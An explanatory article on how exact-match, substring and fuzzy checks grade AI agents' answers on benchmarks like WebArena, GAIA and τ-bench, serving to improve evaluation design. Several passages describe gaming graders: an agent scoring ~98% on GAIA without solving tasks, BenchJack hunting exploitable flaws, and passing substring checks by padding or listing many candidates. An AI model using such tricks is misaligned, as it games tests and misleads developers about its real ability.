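# Exact-match, substring and fuzzy answer checks in web-browsing and question-answering agent tasks

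## How a program grades an agent's final answer

Exact-match, substring and fuzzy answer checks are short programs that grade what AI agents write. An agent here is a language model that carries out an instruction through a series of actions, such as opening web pages, running searches, clicking buttons and filling in forms. If the instruction is a question, the agent finishes by submitting a short text, its final answer. The check compares this text with the reference answer, which is the expected text stored by the people who built the test, and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Developers compare agents by the percentage of tasks they pass on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks.

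The program compares only the agent's final answer with the reference answer. Which pages the agent opened, whether it misread one, and whether it guessed at the end affect the grade only if they change the final answer.

### One question, from instruction to score

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used test environment for web-browsing agents. It contains working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab site for software projects and a shop's administration system, along with a map and an offline Wikipedia, and any researcher can host it. Live sites block bots and change their content without warning, which makes results hard to compare, and the copies avoid both problems. Some of the 812 tasks require the agent to change something, such as posting to the forum, and some require it to reach a particular page. Information-seeking tasks require a text answer,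 such as the date on which the user last bought shampoo, which the agent has to find in the order history.

The WebArena prompt includes a worked example in which the agent must find the price of an HP inkjet fax machine. The agent receives the current page as an accessibility tree, a text outline that numbers each element. The elements include a link with the machine's name, the text `$279.49` and a button that adds the item to the cart. The agent reasons that this is the right product and that the page gives its price, then issues the action `stop` with `$279.49` as the argument. This action ends the run, and its argument is the final answer. If the stored reference is also `$279.49`, the score is 1. An agent that submitted the price from a neighbouring listing instead would score 0, even if its earlier steps were sensible.

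For the real tasks, two annotators worked out the answer to each question and a third settled any disagreement. Some tasks have no answer. For example, the shop's site gives no contact number, so the reference answer to a request for one is "N/A". The full version of the prompt tells the agent to submit "N/A" whenever it believes a task is impossible.

A price is easy to compare. Other answers come in many wordings, so WebArena has three comparisons, and each task's annotation names the one to use:

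- Exact match demands equality: when the question is which customer has the most cancellations, only "Samantha Jones" passes.
- The required-substring check, `must_include` in WebArena, demands inclusion: a request for a customer's name and email passes if "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" both appear somewhere in the final answer.
- Fuzzy match accepts closeness: WebArena asks a language model whether the answer means the same as "walking: 2h58min", and other designers compute a score from the words that answer and reference share.

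People also fail these checks. Zhou and colleagues had five computer science graduate students try a sample of the tasks, and the students passed 74.68% of the information-seeking ones. Half of their failures across all task types were slips such as giving a travel distance when asked for travel time, or a name without the requested email address.

### Why designers grade this way

Checking the outcome allows an agent to reach the answer by any route. Many earlier tests of web agents instead compared the agent's actions with a recorded sequence of correct actions, and Zhou and colleagues objected that this ignores alternative solutions.

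Human graders could also judge outcomes, but they are slow and would have to repeat the work for every new agent. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), who built *GAIA*, a benchmark of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, argue that human grading becomes less feasible as outputs get longer and tasks get harder. They also argue that grading by a language model requires a stronger model than the one being tested, which rules it out for the newest models, and that such graders have biases that are easy to miss, such as favoring whichever option comes first. The need for a stronger model is less of a problem when the grader has a reference answer, because comparing two answers is usually easier than finding one. WebArena's fuzzy match relies on this.

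Mialon and colleagues wanted evaluation that is "automated, fast, and factual", and they achieved it by limiting GAIA to questions with one short correct answer. One question asks for the actual enrolment in a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients (reference: 90). A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and requires a surname and a number of minutes (reference: "White; 5876"). The prompt tells the model to finish with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and then a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. This design excludes tasks such as writing a travel plan or a literature review, which have no single short answer.

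A plain string comparison also gives the same verdict on every rerun, in any laboratory, and costs almost nothing. Developers don't have to write it themselves, because Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes ready-made graders that a test author can pick by name. Its *Scorers* page lists `exact()`, `includes()`, `f1()` for word overlap and `model_graded_qa()` for grading by a model. Only the model-graded version is somewhat more expensive and less repeatable, because it calls a language model whose verdict may vary.

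Grading by program still takes human labour, but most of it comes at the start, when someone has to write questions that have only one answer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) describe their benchmark, *τ-bench*, as trading slow, careful annotation for fast grading. To find ambiguous instructions, they ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times and inspected every task that agents rarely or never passed.

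### Where the checks are in use

τ-bench puts the agent in the role of a customer-service representative, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The reward is a product of two parts. One part is 1 if the shop's database ends in exactly the expected state, with the bottle returned and nothing else changed. The other is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". A failure on either part makes the whole reward 0. The substring check here covers everything the agent wrote to the customer, so a required number has a whole conversation in which to turn up.

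Later benchmarks have reused WebArena's grading as well as its sites. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 532 tasks that are more tedious than WebArena's, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts, and keeps all three string comparisons. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), which presents a browsing agent for long tasks, describes the same rules for both WebArena and WebChoreArena. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an audited re-release of the original tasks, instead replaces substring matching and the language-model judge with comparisons suited to the type of answer, such as a date or a number.

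GAIA checks whether the agent's answer nearly exactly matches the reference answer. Before comparing the two strings, it normalizes (rewrites) both in a way that depends on whether the reference is a number, a string or a list. GAIA was still a standard test two years after its release, when *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 language models on its 165 public validation questions.

The oldest of these settings is open-domain question answering, where a system answers general-knowledge questions from a large collection of documents. Its common datasets include HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, and Natural Questions. Zhou and colleagues say their exact-match check is similar to the one used in this field. But the answers to their questions are often several pages deep in one user's account, where a simple retrieval step will not reach them.

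### Wrong answers that pass, right answers that fail

A false positive is a wrong answer that the check passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena. The question asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport, and the reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent reported a 45-minute walk and an 8-minute drive, which add up to 53 minutes. The language model doing the fuzzy match marked this answer correct.

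A false negative is a right answer that the check marks wrong. Miyai and colleagues describe a WebArena task in which the agent had to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The agent bought a product with a 100% rating, the highest possible, but failed because the stored reference was a statement that the site cannot sort by rating and that the category has too many products. Better string matching would not have fixed this result, because the reference itself was wrong. Citing earlier audits, Miyai and colleagues report that about 20% of WebArena tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors.

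False positives raise an agent's score and false negatives lower it, so a score can look plausible even when it includes many of both. The balance depends on the kind of check. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic verdicts on web tasks with those of expert annotators. It found that rule-based checks consistently undercount successes, while a language-model judge mostly overcounts them. Miyai and colleagues add that such errors mattered little while agents failed most tasks. The best agent in the original WebArena experiments passed 14.41% of them. Once agents pass most of a benchmark, faulty verdicts make up a growing share of the remaining failures, and a difference of a few points between two agents may come from the grading. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people review all 165 tasks in a subset of WebArena and count the false negatives.

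### Did the agent do the task, and did the task test anything?

A program can correctly grade a task as completed even when the agent lacks the ability being tested. Zhu and colleagues therefore separate two properties of a benchmark. Outcome validity means that a passing result indicates that the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.

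The 53-minute answer breaks outcome validity because it passed even though the task was not done. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar but subtler gap in τ-bench. The store's policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before processing a return. An agent that skips this step can still leave the database in the right state and mention the right numbers, so they say a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success.

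Task validity can fail even when the answer check works correctly. If the answer to a question meant to test browsing appears in plain text in the model's training data, the model can recall it and pass without browsing. Mialon and colleagues tried to prevent this by using questions whose answers take several steps to assemble and should not exist in plain text anywhere. An able agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that rate limits on WebArena's websites stopped agents from completing tasks.

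Some failures are hard to classify as problems of task validity or outcome validity. In τ-bench, a customer may ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, and some of these tasks have no required strings, so an agent that does nothing passes them. Zhu and colleagues first present this as a failure of task validity, because the agent passes without knowing the ticket rules, but their tally of findings attributes it to two items on their outcome-validity checklist. Both readings are defensible. The idle agent completes the task if the task is only to leave the booking unchanged, but the check wrongly passes it if the task is to explain to the customer why no refund is possible.

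A stricter comparison between the final answer and the reference can improve outcome validity, but it cannot stop a model from passing with an answer it knew beforehand.

### The same check as a training reward

Developers also use these comparisons to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. An answer check can supply that reward with no change to its code. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) notes that earlier frameworks for search agents mainly reward the outcome. It gives exact match as a representative case, with a reward of 1 if the final answer equals one of the accepted answers after normalization and 0 otherwise. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists exact match as the reward for the search agent Search-R1. For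 another search agent, ReSearcher, it lists token F1, a word-overlap score between 0 and 1.

*SEEDS* (2026) trained a search agent on 79,168 questions from Natural Questions and 90,447 from HotpotQA, over 500 updates to the model. The exact-match reward grades the whole search with a single comparison of two short strings, and is given once per attempt, at the last token (word fragment) the model writes. *SEEDS* adds a bonus for opening documents that contain useful evidence. If its record of the agent's actions is inconsistent, it discards the bonus but keeps the exact-match reward.

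During training, accepting a wrong answer makes the model more likely to answer that way again, whereas on a benchmark the same error only adds one point to one score. If the check rejects a right answer during training, the model gets no reward for the search that found it.

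## Exact match, normalization and answer format

Applied literally, exact match fails "samantha jones" when the reference is "Samantha Jones". Most programs therefore normalize both strings before comparing them, for example by putting everything in lower case. If *a* is the final answer, *r* the reference and *N* the normalization, the check passes when

*N*(*a*) = *N*(*r*)

and fails otherwise. If *N* changes nothing, the check is plain equality.

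Benchmarks that report "exact match" can normalize answers differently before comparing them, so one has to read a benchmark's code to find out which answers it accepts. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives the metric as exact-match accuracy, and the older question-answering dataset SQuAD also reports an exact-match score. However, SQuAD's program treats -4.6 and 4.6 as the same answer, and GAIA's does not.

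### SQuAD: four steps in a fixed order

SQuAD is a reading-comprehension dataset in which each question comes with a paragraph that contains the answer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, datasets and code, has a copy of the official evaluation script. Its normalization has four steps:

1. Put the string in lower case.
2. Delete all punctuation, closing up the gap.
3. Replace the words "a", "an" and "the" with a space.
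4. Reduce every run of spaces to one space and trim the ends.

The script lowercases "The Eiffel Tower!", then removes the exclamation mark, then the article, leaving "eiffel tower". It compares the result with every stored reference for that question and keeps the best score. A question with no submitted answer scores 0.

The order of the steps affects the result. The script removes the hyphen before it removes articles, so the band name "a-ha" becomes "aha". If it removed articles first, it would also delete the "a" before the hyphen and reduce the name to "ha".

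Punctuation here means the 32 marks in the basic ASCII character set, roughly those on a US keyboard. The longer dash in "1990–1995" is not one of them, so it stays in the answer, which then does not match a reference with an ordinary hyphen. Accents are also kept, so "Café" and "Cafe" count as different answers.

Other developers have reused these rules outside reading comprehension. PyTerrier, a toolkit for document retrieval experiments, copies the function and credits the SQuAD script. The rules were written for answers that a system could copy from a given paragraph, but developers now also use them to grade systems that search for their own documents and phrase their own answers.

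### GAIA: the reference decides which rules apply

GAIA's scorer, which Hugging Face also hosts, starts by inspecting the reference and then applies one of three procedures.

If Python can parse the reference as a number, the scorer removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer, tries to parse the rest as a number, and checks whether the two numbers are equal. For example, "$1,000" matches a reference of 1000, and "90.0" matches 90. If the answer can't be parsed, the scorer replaces it with infinity, so it fails against any finite reference.

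This procedure does not allow for rounding, and the only units it ignores are those two symbols. One GAIA question asks for the volume, in cubic metres, of a fish bag in a student paper about feeding a dragon, and the reference answer is 0.1777. The answer "0.178" would fail, and so would "0.1777 m^3", even though the question specifies cubic metres.

If the reference is not a number but contains a comma or semicolon, the scorer treats it as a list. It splits both strings at every comma and semicolon and fails the answer if the two lists differ in length. Otherwise it compares the elements in order. If a reference element is a number, the scorer checks it as it would a single-number answer. For other elements, it deletes spaces and lowercases letters but keeps punctuation. The answer "white, 5876" passes against the reference "White; 5876", but "White; 5,876" fails because the thousands comma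 creates a third element.

GAIA's scorer treats any other reference as plain text, deleting all spaces and punctuation and lowercasing what remains. According to a comment in the code, it deletes spaces so that "seagull" and "sea gull" match. Hazy Research, a Stanford group with its own version of the scorer, tests that "hello world" becomes "helloworld". Unlike SQuAD's script, GAIA's scorer keeps articles.

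Because the scorer chooses its procedure by looking for commas, it treats "January 12, 2020" and "Paris, France" as two-element lists. "St Louis" passes against "St. Louis" when the city is the whole answer but fails when it is one element of a list. The scorer also splits a reference stored as "1,000" into "1" and "000", because Python does not read a number with a comma in it. The answer "1000" then fails for having one element instead of two, while "1, 0" passes.

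Python also parses a few words as numbers. It converts "Nan", the name of a province in Thailand, to a "not a number" value that equals nothing, including itself. If "Nan" were a reference, the correct answer would always fail. If the reference were "Infinity", a wrong answer such as "Paris" would pass, because the scorer converts any answer it cannot parse as a number to infinity. Both references are hypothetical, but a test author can rule out such cases by scoring each reference as if it were an agent's answer, along with a few wrong answers.

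### WebArena: plain equality

In WebArena's exact match, as Zhou and colleagues define it, *N* leaves the text unchanged. WebArena can skip normalization here because its annotators choose a comparison for each task. They can reserve exact match for answers with one likely wording, such as a customer's name, and use a looser check for the rest. SQuAD and GAIA apply one program to every question, so that program has to handle every kind of answer.

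The table shows the results of all three checks on the same pairs. Adding a step to WebArena's check that lowercases both strings would not change its results for these pairs.

| Reference | Final answer | Same answer? | SQuAD | GAIA | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 minutes | 63 min | yes | fail | fail | fail |
| 1000 | 1,000 | yes | pass | pass | fail |
| 1,000 | 1000 | yes | pass | fail | fail |
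| Paris, Rome | Rome, Paris | yes, if order is irrelevant | fail | fail | fail |
| United Kingdom | UK | yes | fail | fail | fail |
| January 12, 2020 | 12 January 2020 | yes | fail | fail | fail |
| January 12, 2020 | January 12 2020 | yes | pass | fail | fail |
| The Great Gatsby | Great Gatsby | yes | pass | fail | fail |
| seagull | sea gull | yes | fail | pass | fail |
| -4.6 | 4.6 | no | pass | fail | fail |
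| 4.41 | 441 | no | pass | fail | fail |
| 4.41 kg | 44.1 kg | no | pass | pass | fail |
| 1/12/2020 | 11/2/2020 | no | pass | pass | fail |

Plain equality accepts no wrong answers in this table, but it rejects all nine right ones. SQuAD's script accepts four of the right answers and all four wrong ones. GAIA's scorer accepts two right answers and two wrong ones. These counts depend on which examples were chosen, so they don't measure how often each case occurs in practice.

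None of the three programs can match answers that differ from the reference by an abbreviation, an alias, or the order of a date or list. Deleting characters cannot turn "UK" into "United Kingdom", for example. A test author can handle such cases by storing several references, as SQuAD does, but has to think of the aliases in advance. A check could also sort list elements before comparing them, but that would be wrong for a question that asks for cities from north to south.

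### What an extra step gains and costs

Suppose a developer adds a step *M* after the existing normalization *N*, so that an answer *a* matches the reference *r* when *M*(*N*(*a*)) = *M*(*N*(*r*)). Every pair that passed before still passes, because applying *M* to two equal strings gives equal results. Some pairs that used to fail may now pass as well, which removes a false negative if the answer is right and adds a false positive if it is wrong.

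SQuAD's normalization steps can make different answers identical. "Vitamin A" becomes "vitamin" because the script removes the "A" as an article. "The Who" (the band) and "WHO" (the World Health Organization) both become "who". The programming languages "C", "C++" and "C#" all become "c".

Normalization can make a wrong answer match the right one, and how much this matters depends on which wrong answers agents write. An agent asked about the World Health Organization is unlikely to name the rock band The Who, so it rarely matters that "WHO" and "The Who" both normalize to "who". But sign errors and misplaced decimal points are common in arithmetic, and an agent that subtracts two numbers in the wrong order gets the right digits with the wrong sign. Deleting "-" and "." therefore makes some of the most likely wrong answers match the right ones. This risk is small for SQuAD, whose answers are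 phrases from a paragraph, and larger for agents that compute totals and differences from web pages.

A new normalization step is guaranteed to preserve existing matches only if it is added at the end. With punctuation removal alone, "aha" matches "a-ha". If a developer inserts article removal before it, the "a" in "a-ha" is removed as an article, leaving "ha", which no longer matches "aha".

GAIA's scorer partly avoids the trade-off because its steps depend on the type of the reference answer. It compares numbers as numbers, so it accepts "1,000" for 1000 but still distinguishes 441 from 4.41. SQuAD's script accepts both pairs, and plain equality rejects both. A check that uses the answer's type can therefore make fewer false acceptances and fewer false rejections. However, its verdict depends on which string is the reference, as the two rows with 1,000 in the table show.

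Graders also differ in which characters they remove from a number before comparing it with the reference. According to UK AISI's documentation, the numeric mode of Inspect's `match()` grader strips dollar, euro and pound signs, thousands separators, and the asterisks and underscores that mark bold or italic text. GAIA's number procedure removes the dollar sign but not the euro sign or asterisks. An agent that answers `**90**` therefore fails on GAIA when the reference is the number 90. An agent that answers `**Samantha Jones**` passes because the text procedure deletes punctuation.

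### Which collisions GAIA's scorer allows

The lost minus sign and the lost decimal point do not affect GAIA when the reference is a bare number, because the scorer keeps both characters and compares values. However, the scorer can reject a correct answer that uses the typographic minus sign (−). Python cannot read this character as part of a number, so an agent that writes −4.6 with it instead of the keyboard hyphen fails against "-4.6".

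The protection ends once the reference includes a unit or symbol. Python cannot read "-5 °C" as a number, so the scorer treats it as text and deletes the hyphen, and "5 °C" passes. With a reference of "15%", the answer "1.5%" passes because both become "15". With "$4.41", "$441" passes. The mixed number "3 1/2" loses its space and slash, so "312" passes. Dates lose their slashes too, so "1/12/2020" and "11/2/2020" both become "1122020".

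Two scoring errors remain even for bare numbers. The scorer deletes percent signs from the agent's answer without dividing by 100, so "0.15%" passes against 0.15, a value a hundred times larger. It also deletes commas, so "4,6", written with a comma as the decimal mark, becomes 46. That answer fails when the reference is 4.6 and passes when it is 46.

A test author can avoid most of this by putting the unit in the question and storing only the number. GAIA's reference answers often have this form, as in 90, +4.6, 0.1777 and "White; 5876". The scorer compares all of these numbers numerically, and an agent that lost a sign or moved a decimal point would fail.

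A team at UC Berkeley built an agent that scored roughly 98% on GAIA without solving any tasks, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). Collisions in GAIA's text procedure could not have produced this score. To benefit from a collision, an agent must submit the same letters and digits as the reference, in the same order, so it must already have almost the whole answer.

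Published answers could let an agent pass an exact-match check without doing the task. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* describes the validation set as fully public and the test set's answers as private. An agent may not have to look for the validation file to find an answer. A user reported on Hugging Face that Bing had indexed the dataset's page, and that a search for the title of the dragon paper returned a snippet with both the question and the answer, 0.1777. The user's team relied on the validation questions to track progress during development. An agent searching the web in good faith could have read the answer on the results page, and every version of exact match would have correctly accepted it, so the failure is one of task validity.

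### People re-grade what a strict script failed

Researchers can measure how many right answers a strict check rejects by having people review the rejected answers. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines. The agent loads data from several sources into a warehouse and transforms it into specified tables, and a script compares each column with a stored reference column. As with checks on text answers, the script must determine whether two differently written values are the same.

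In one task, the agent had to fill a column described only as "The GNP growth rate of the country." For Aruba it produced the fraction 0.0441, while the reference gave the same rate as a percentage, 4.41. All 178 values in the column differed from the reference by a factor of exactly 100, and the script matched none of them.

Neither SQuAD's normalization nor GAIA's would have helped, because SQuAD's turns the two strings into "00441" and "441", and GAIA's compares two unequal numbers. To accept this answer, a check has to tolerate a factor of 100, so it will also accept a rate that really is wrong by that factor. In a column of 178 values, the constant ratio is good evidence that the two sides merely use different scales, but there is no such pattern in a single final answer of "0.0441".

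Zanoli and colleagues examined 660 mismatched columns from 81 failed tasks. For each column, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 tried to reconstruct the query that would produce the reference values, and a data engineer then reviewed every report. They classed 156 columns (23.6%) as correct answers that the script had marked wrong. The paper calls these "evaluation false positives" because the script falsely reported an error, but in the terms used here they are false negatives. Most of the remaining mismatches, 442, were mistakes by the tested agent.

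The team then patched the script to treat "true" and 1 as equal, allow small rounding differences, match percentages to their decimal equivalents, accept alternative ways of writing a missing value, and ignore row order where the task specifies none. Each patch carries the same kind of risk as a normalization step. For instance, a missing value and a zero are interchangeable in some columns but mean different things in others.

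To test the patches, three engineers judged 50 columns by majority vote. They saw each column's description, the reference values and the agent's values, but neither script's result.

| Verdicts of the two scripts | Columns in the benchmark | Columns sampled | Equivalent, according to the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,572 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the patched script passes | 156 | 20 | 20 |
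| Both fail | 474 | 15 | 7 |

The engineers accepted all 20 of the rescued columns they saw (middle row), which supports the patches. This test is not fully independent, because the team wrote the patches to fit the mismatches found in these same columns.

The last row is harder to interpret. It covers 474 columns that the audit had attributed to the agent's mistakes or to ambiguous descriptions, yet the engineers considered almost half of the sample equivalent to the reference. Zanoli and colleagues take this as a sign that their corrections are conservative. It could also mean that the engineers, who judged from values and a short description, were more lenient than the audit, which traced each query. The sample had only 15 columns, so the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%.

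The paper's summary of this group mistakenly reports that the scripts agreed with the engineers on none of the 15 columns. If the engineers accepted 7, they rejected the other 8, and both scripts rejected those 8 too. The patched script therefore agreed with the engineers on 43 of the 50 columns (86%, not the reported 70%), and the original script agreed on 23 (46%, not 30%).

Small mismatches had a large effect on the benchmark score, because a table passes only if its columns match. With the patched script alone, the same agent's output went from 46 passing tables out of 203 (22.66%) to 61 (30.05%). The team also removed 30 columns whose reference values nobody could derive from the task, which raised the number of passing tables to 66. A second agent went from 41 under the original rules to 66, which eliminated the first agent's five-table lead.

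These numbers come from database columns and do not carry over directly to short answers on web tasks, because one formatting choice repeats through all the values in a column. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Hynek Kydlíček and Greg Gandenberger, who found that unstated assumptions about the answer's format lowered measured performance on mathematics problems by 5.3%.

### Is a format error a real failure?

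Exact match rejects some answers that have the right content in the wrong form. Whether these rejections are errors depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

Zhu and colleagues count a format error as a true failure when the task stated the format. They reason that a stated format leaves fewer ways to express the right answer, so the test author no longer has to foresee every wording. Format also matters in practice because an agent's output often goes straight into another program, and a spreadsheet that needs a number of minutes cannot use "about an hour". An agent that ignores an explicit instruction has also done part of its task badly.

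ServiceNow's audited version of WebArena builds on this view. The company's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that the developers added the required format to the task text the agent reads and reworded some requests so that a program could verify the answers. Because the agent is told the format, a badly formatted answer is now the agent's error rather than the grader's.

The opposing argument is that a web-browsing benchmark should measure browsing rather than formatting. Someone who asks how long a walk takes is happy with "63 min". If one model finds more correct answers but breaks the format more often, a combined score can rank it below a model that is worse at finding answers. A developer who reads that score may work on search when the problem is a missing instruction about units.

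Checks enforce stated formats unevenly. One GAIA question asks for a percentage above or below a standard and tells the agent to write plus or minus and a number rounded to one decimal place. The reference answer is "+4.6". GAIA's scorer also passes "4.6", "4.60" and "$4.6", which all break the instruction, but fails "+4.6 percentage points", which is no more serious an error. The result depends on which characters the scorer is programmed to delete. Treating format errors as true failures makes sense only if the check enforces the rules stated in the task.

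There is much less reason to fail an answer over its format when the task did not state the format. Zhu and colleagues' checklist requires benchmarks to specify the answer format in the task description, and they criticise graders that require an unstated opening such as "Answer:". Zanoli and colleagues object that such grading pushes developers to make their models "guess arbitrary formatting conventions" instead of getting the logic right. The description of the growth-rate column gave the agent no way to tell whether the reference was a fraction or a percentage.

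Yet Zanoli and colleagues excuse only some of the mismatches caused by unstated choices. They kept 32 columns with ambiguous descriptions in the benchmark because, in their view, a capable agent should handle uncertainty. One of these columns asks for a football team's wins in "the 2010 season". The agent used the 2009/2010 season, while the reference answer used 2010/2011. Both readings are defensible, as are both readings of "growth rate", so it may seem arbitrary to accept the agent's answer in one case and fail it in the other.

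A better reason to distinguish format errors from wrong answers is that a user can correct a format error without looking anything up. Anyone who understands that 0.0441 is a fraction can convert it to 4.41%, but a user who wanted the wins for 2010/2011 cannot work them out from the wins for 2009/2010. By this test, "63 min", "12 January 2020" and a list in the wrong order are format errors because all the information is there, while a correctly formatted "53 minutes" for a 63-minute journey is a wrong answer. To measure both skills, a benchmark can separately report how often the answer contained the right information and how often it also had the required form.

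## Required-substring checks

A required-substring check ignores the form of an answer and tests only whether the reference appears somewhere in it. If the reference is "63 minutes", the answer "The whole trip takes 63 minutes." fails exact match but passes this check. Some tasks have several required strings, and the answer must then contain all of them. For a final answer *a*, required strings *r*₁ to *r*ₖ and a normalization *N*, the check passes when

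*N*(*r*ᵢ) is a substring of *N*(*a*) for every *i* from 1 to *k*.

A substring is an unbroken run of characters, so "63 minutes" is not a substring of "63 long minutes". The run can begin or end in the middle of a word or number, so "63" is a substring of "1630".

With a single reference and the same normalization, any answer that passes exact match also passes the substring check, because every string contains itself. Switching from exact match to a substring check can therefore only remove false negatives and add false positives. The same is true of adding a normalization step, but that merges only a few spellings of one answer, while a substring check accepts any text that contains the reference, whatever its length or other content.

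### `must_include` in WebArena

In the WebArena task that asks for a customer's name and email address, the answer "The customer is Sean Miller (sean@gmail.com)." passes because it contains both required strings. An answer with only the name fails, while one with the name, email address and phone number passes.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the string comparison is the only test in many WebArena tasks. Other tasks also test which page the agent ended on or what a page contains. OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, a grader for WebChoreArena that runs WebArena's evaluation code, multiplies the results of these tests, so failing any of them makes the score 0. It also lets a test author list alternatives in a required string, separated by `|OR|`, so that either "UK" or "United Kingdom" is accepted, for example.

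A plain substring check can accept wrong answers when the reference is very short. If the correct number of cancelled orders is 0, an answer containing "10", "2023" or "$40.00" would pass. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark's code for exploitable flaws. They report that `must_include` searches the output of `word_tokenize`, a function from the Python library NLTK that splits text into words, numbers and punctuation marks. The output for "I cancelled 10 orders" includes "10" but not "0", so the check rejects this wrong answer.

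Comparing the reference with one token of the answer at a time does not work for longer references. No single token equals "Sean Miller", and `word_tokenize` splits "sean@gmail.com" into three tokens at the @ sign. A program can avoid this problem by splitting the answer into words only if the task has just one required string and that string is very short. Otherwise, it searches the unsplit text.

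Such a branch protects only the cases that meet its condition. If "very short" means one character, the reference "10" is too long for the branch, so the program finds it in "2010". A task that requires both "3" and "7" has too many strings for the branch, so the program searches the unsplit text and "37" passes.

Splitting an answer into tokens can also reject correct answers. `word_tokenize` keeps "4/5" and "4km" whole, so neither contains "4" as a separate token. An agent that reports a four-star rating as "4/5" would fail a check for "4".

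### Does WebArena's exact match also accept extra text?

Wang and colleagues also write that WebArena's exact match amounts to case-insensitive substring inclusion "in many configurations", but they don't name the configurations or quote the code. If they are right, "Samantha Jones has the most cancellations" would pass on a task where only "Samantha Jones" should.

Other descriptions of the evaluator contradict them. Zhou and colleagues define exact match as equality. Zhu and colleagues criticise it for failing answers that add a modifier to the expected phrase. An inclusion check would pass such answers, because "about 63 minutes" contains "63 minutes". OpenJarvis lists `exact_match` and `must_include` as separate checks in an evaluator it describes as a faithful mirror of the original.

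The claim is therefore probably wrong for the standard evaluator, although a modified copy could behave as claimed. A developer can test a copy by submitting the reference answer plus one extra word on an exact-match task. If that answer passes, the check does not require equality.

### τ-bench searches a whole conversation

In τ-bench, the required strings can appear anywhere in the agent's messages to the customer. For the customer Mei Davis, who is choosing between a return and an exchange, they are "54.04" and "41.64". The answer "You would get $54.04 back" matches the first string, but "about $54" does not. The wrong amount "$254.04" also matches because it contains "54.04".

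The string check also passes if the agent gives the right answer and later contradicts it. For example, an agent might quote $54.04 and then "correct" it to $45.04 in its next message, leaving the customer with the wrong amount.

τ-bench's database test catches some of these errors. Mei Davis wants the option that saves more money, so if the agent swaps the two amounts, she will probably choose the exchange instead of the return, and the database will end in the wrong state. But if a customer only wants a piece of information, the database stays the same whether the agent's reply is right or wrong, and the string check has to catch the error alone.

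Zhu and colleagues point to tasks of this kind that require text as short as "4". An agent can pass them with a random response or by sending the customer all the data it can find.

A rough calculation shows how much the length of the reference matters. Suppose the agent's messages contain five wrong prices of the form 41.64, with random digits. The chance of an accidental match under plain inclusion is then:

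- for "4", which can match any of the 20 digits, 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%;
- for "63", which can match the two digits on either side of each decimal point, 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%;
- for a full price such as "54.04", about 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%.

A τ-bench task that requires two full prices is well protected against accidental matches, while one that requires only "4" has almost no protection. Digits in real prices are not random, and a "4" may be much likelier to appear in some answers than in others, but the difference in protection is large enough that this doesn't change the conclusion.

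These problems concern the original τ-bench. According to its repository, the latest version is τ²-bench, which adds code fixes and a telecom domain.

### Extra text costs nothing

An answer that passes a substring check still passes if any text is added before or after it, because the required strings are still there. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of substring checks follow from this property.

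This holds exactly when normalization only lowercases the text or deletes punctuation. If the program splits the answer into words, the added text must be separate from the original words, because putting "1" directly in front of "0" produces a different number.

Required-substring checks let language models answer in their usual way, with full sentences, units, an explanation or a link to the source. Under exact match, any of these additions could make a right answer fail. The test author can also reduce the reference to its essential part and leave the agent free to phrase the rest. Zhu and colleagues give τ-bench credit for this in their scorecard, because its required strings are minimal and redundant words or variations around them do not affect the result.

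They nevertheless list substring matching's failure to account for extraneous content as a flaw in WebArena. The two judgments are compatible, since extra text may be harmless or may change the answer. A substring check ignores both a phone number after Sean Miller's email address, which does not make the answer wrong, and a second customer's name and email address, which leave the user unsure which customer is meant.

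Required-substring checks also don't penalize combined answers. If one text passes some tasks and another text passes others, joining the two passes all of those tasks. An agent that cannot choose between two candidates therefore never lowers its score by submitting both, and it could even submit a long list of candidates.

The check has the same weakness on questions that ask for a list, even when the agent is honest. Suppose the correct answer to "Which customers complained about a late delivery?" is three names. The check confirms that all three are in the answer but not that other names are absent, so an agent that returns all 40 customers passes. The check measures recall (the share of correct items that the agent found) but not precision (the share of submitted items that are correct).

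Required-substring checks can also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose two agents misread a table and conclude that the total is 39 when it is 42. One submits "39" and fails. The other submits "The page lists 42 orders, but three are returns, so the answer is 39" and passes because its answer contains "42". If a developer then prompts the first agent to explain its answers, its score may rise even though it makes the same mistakes.

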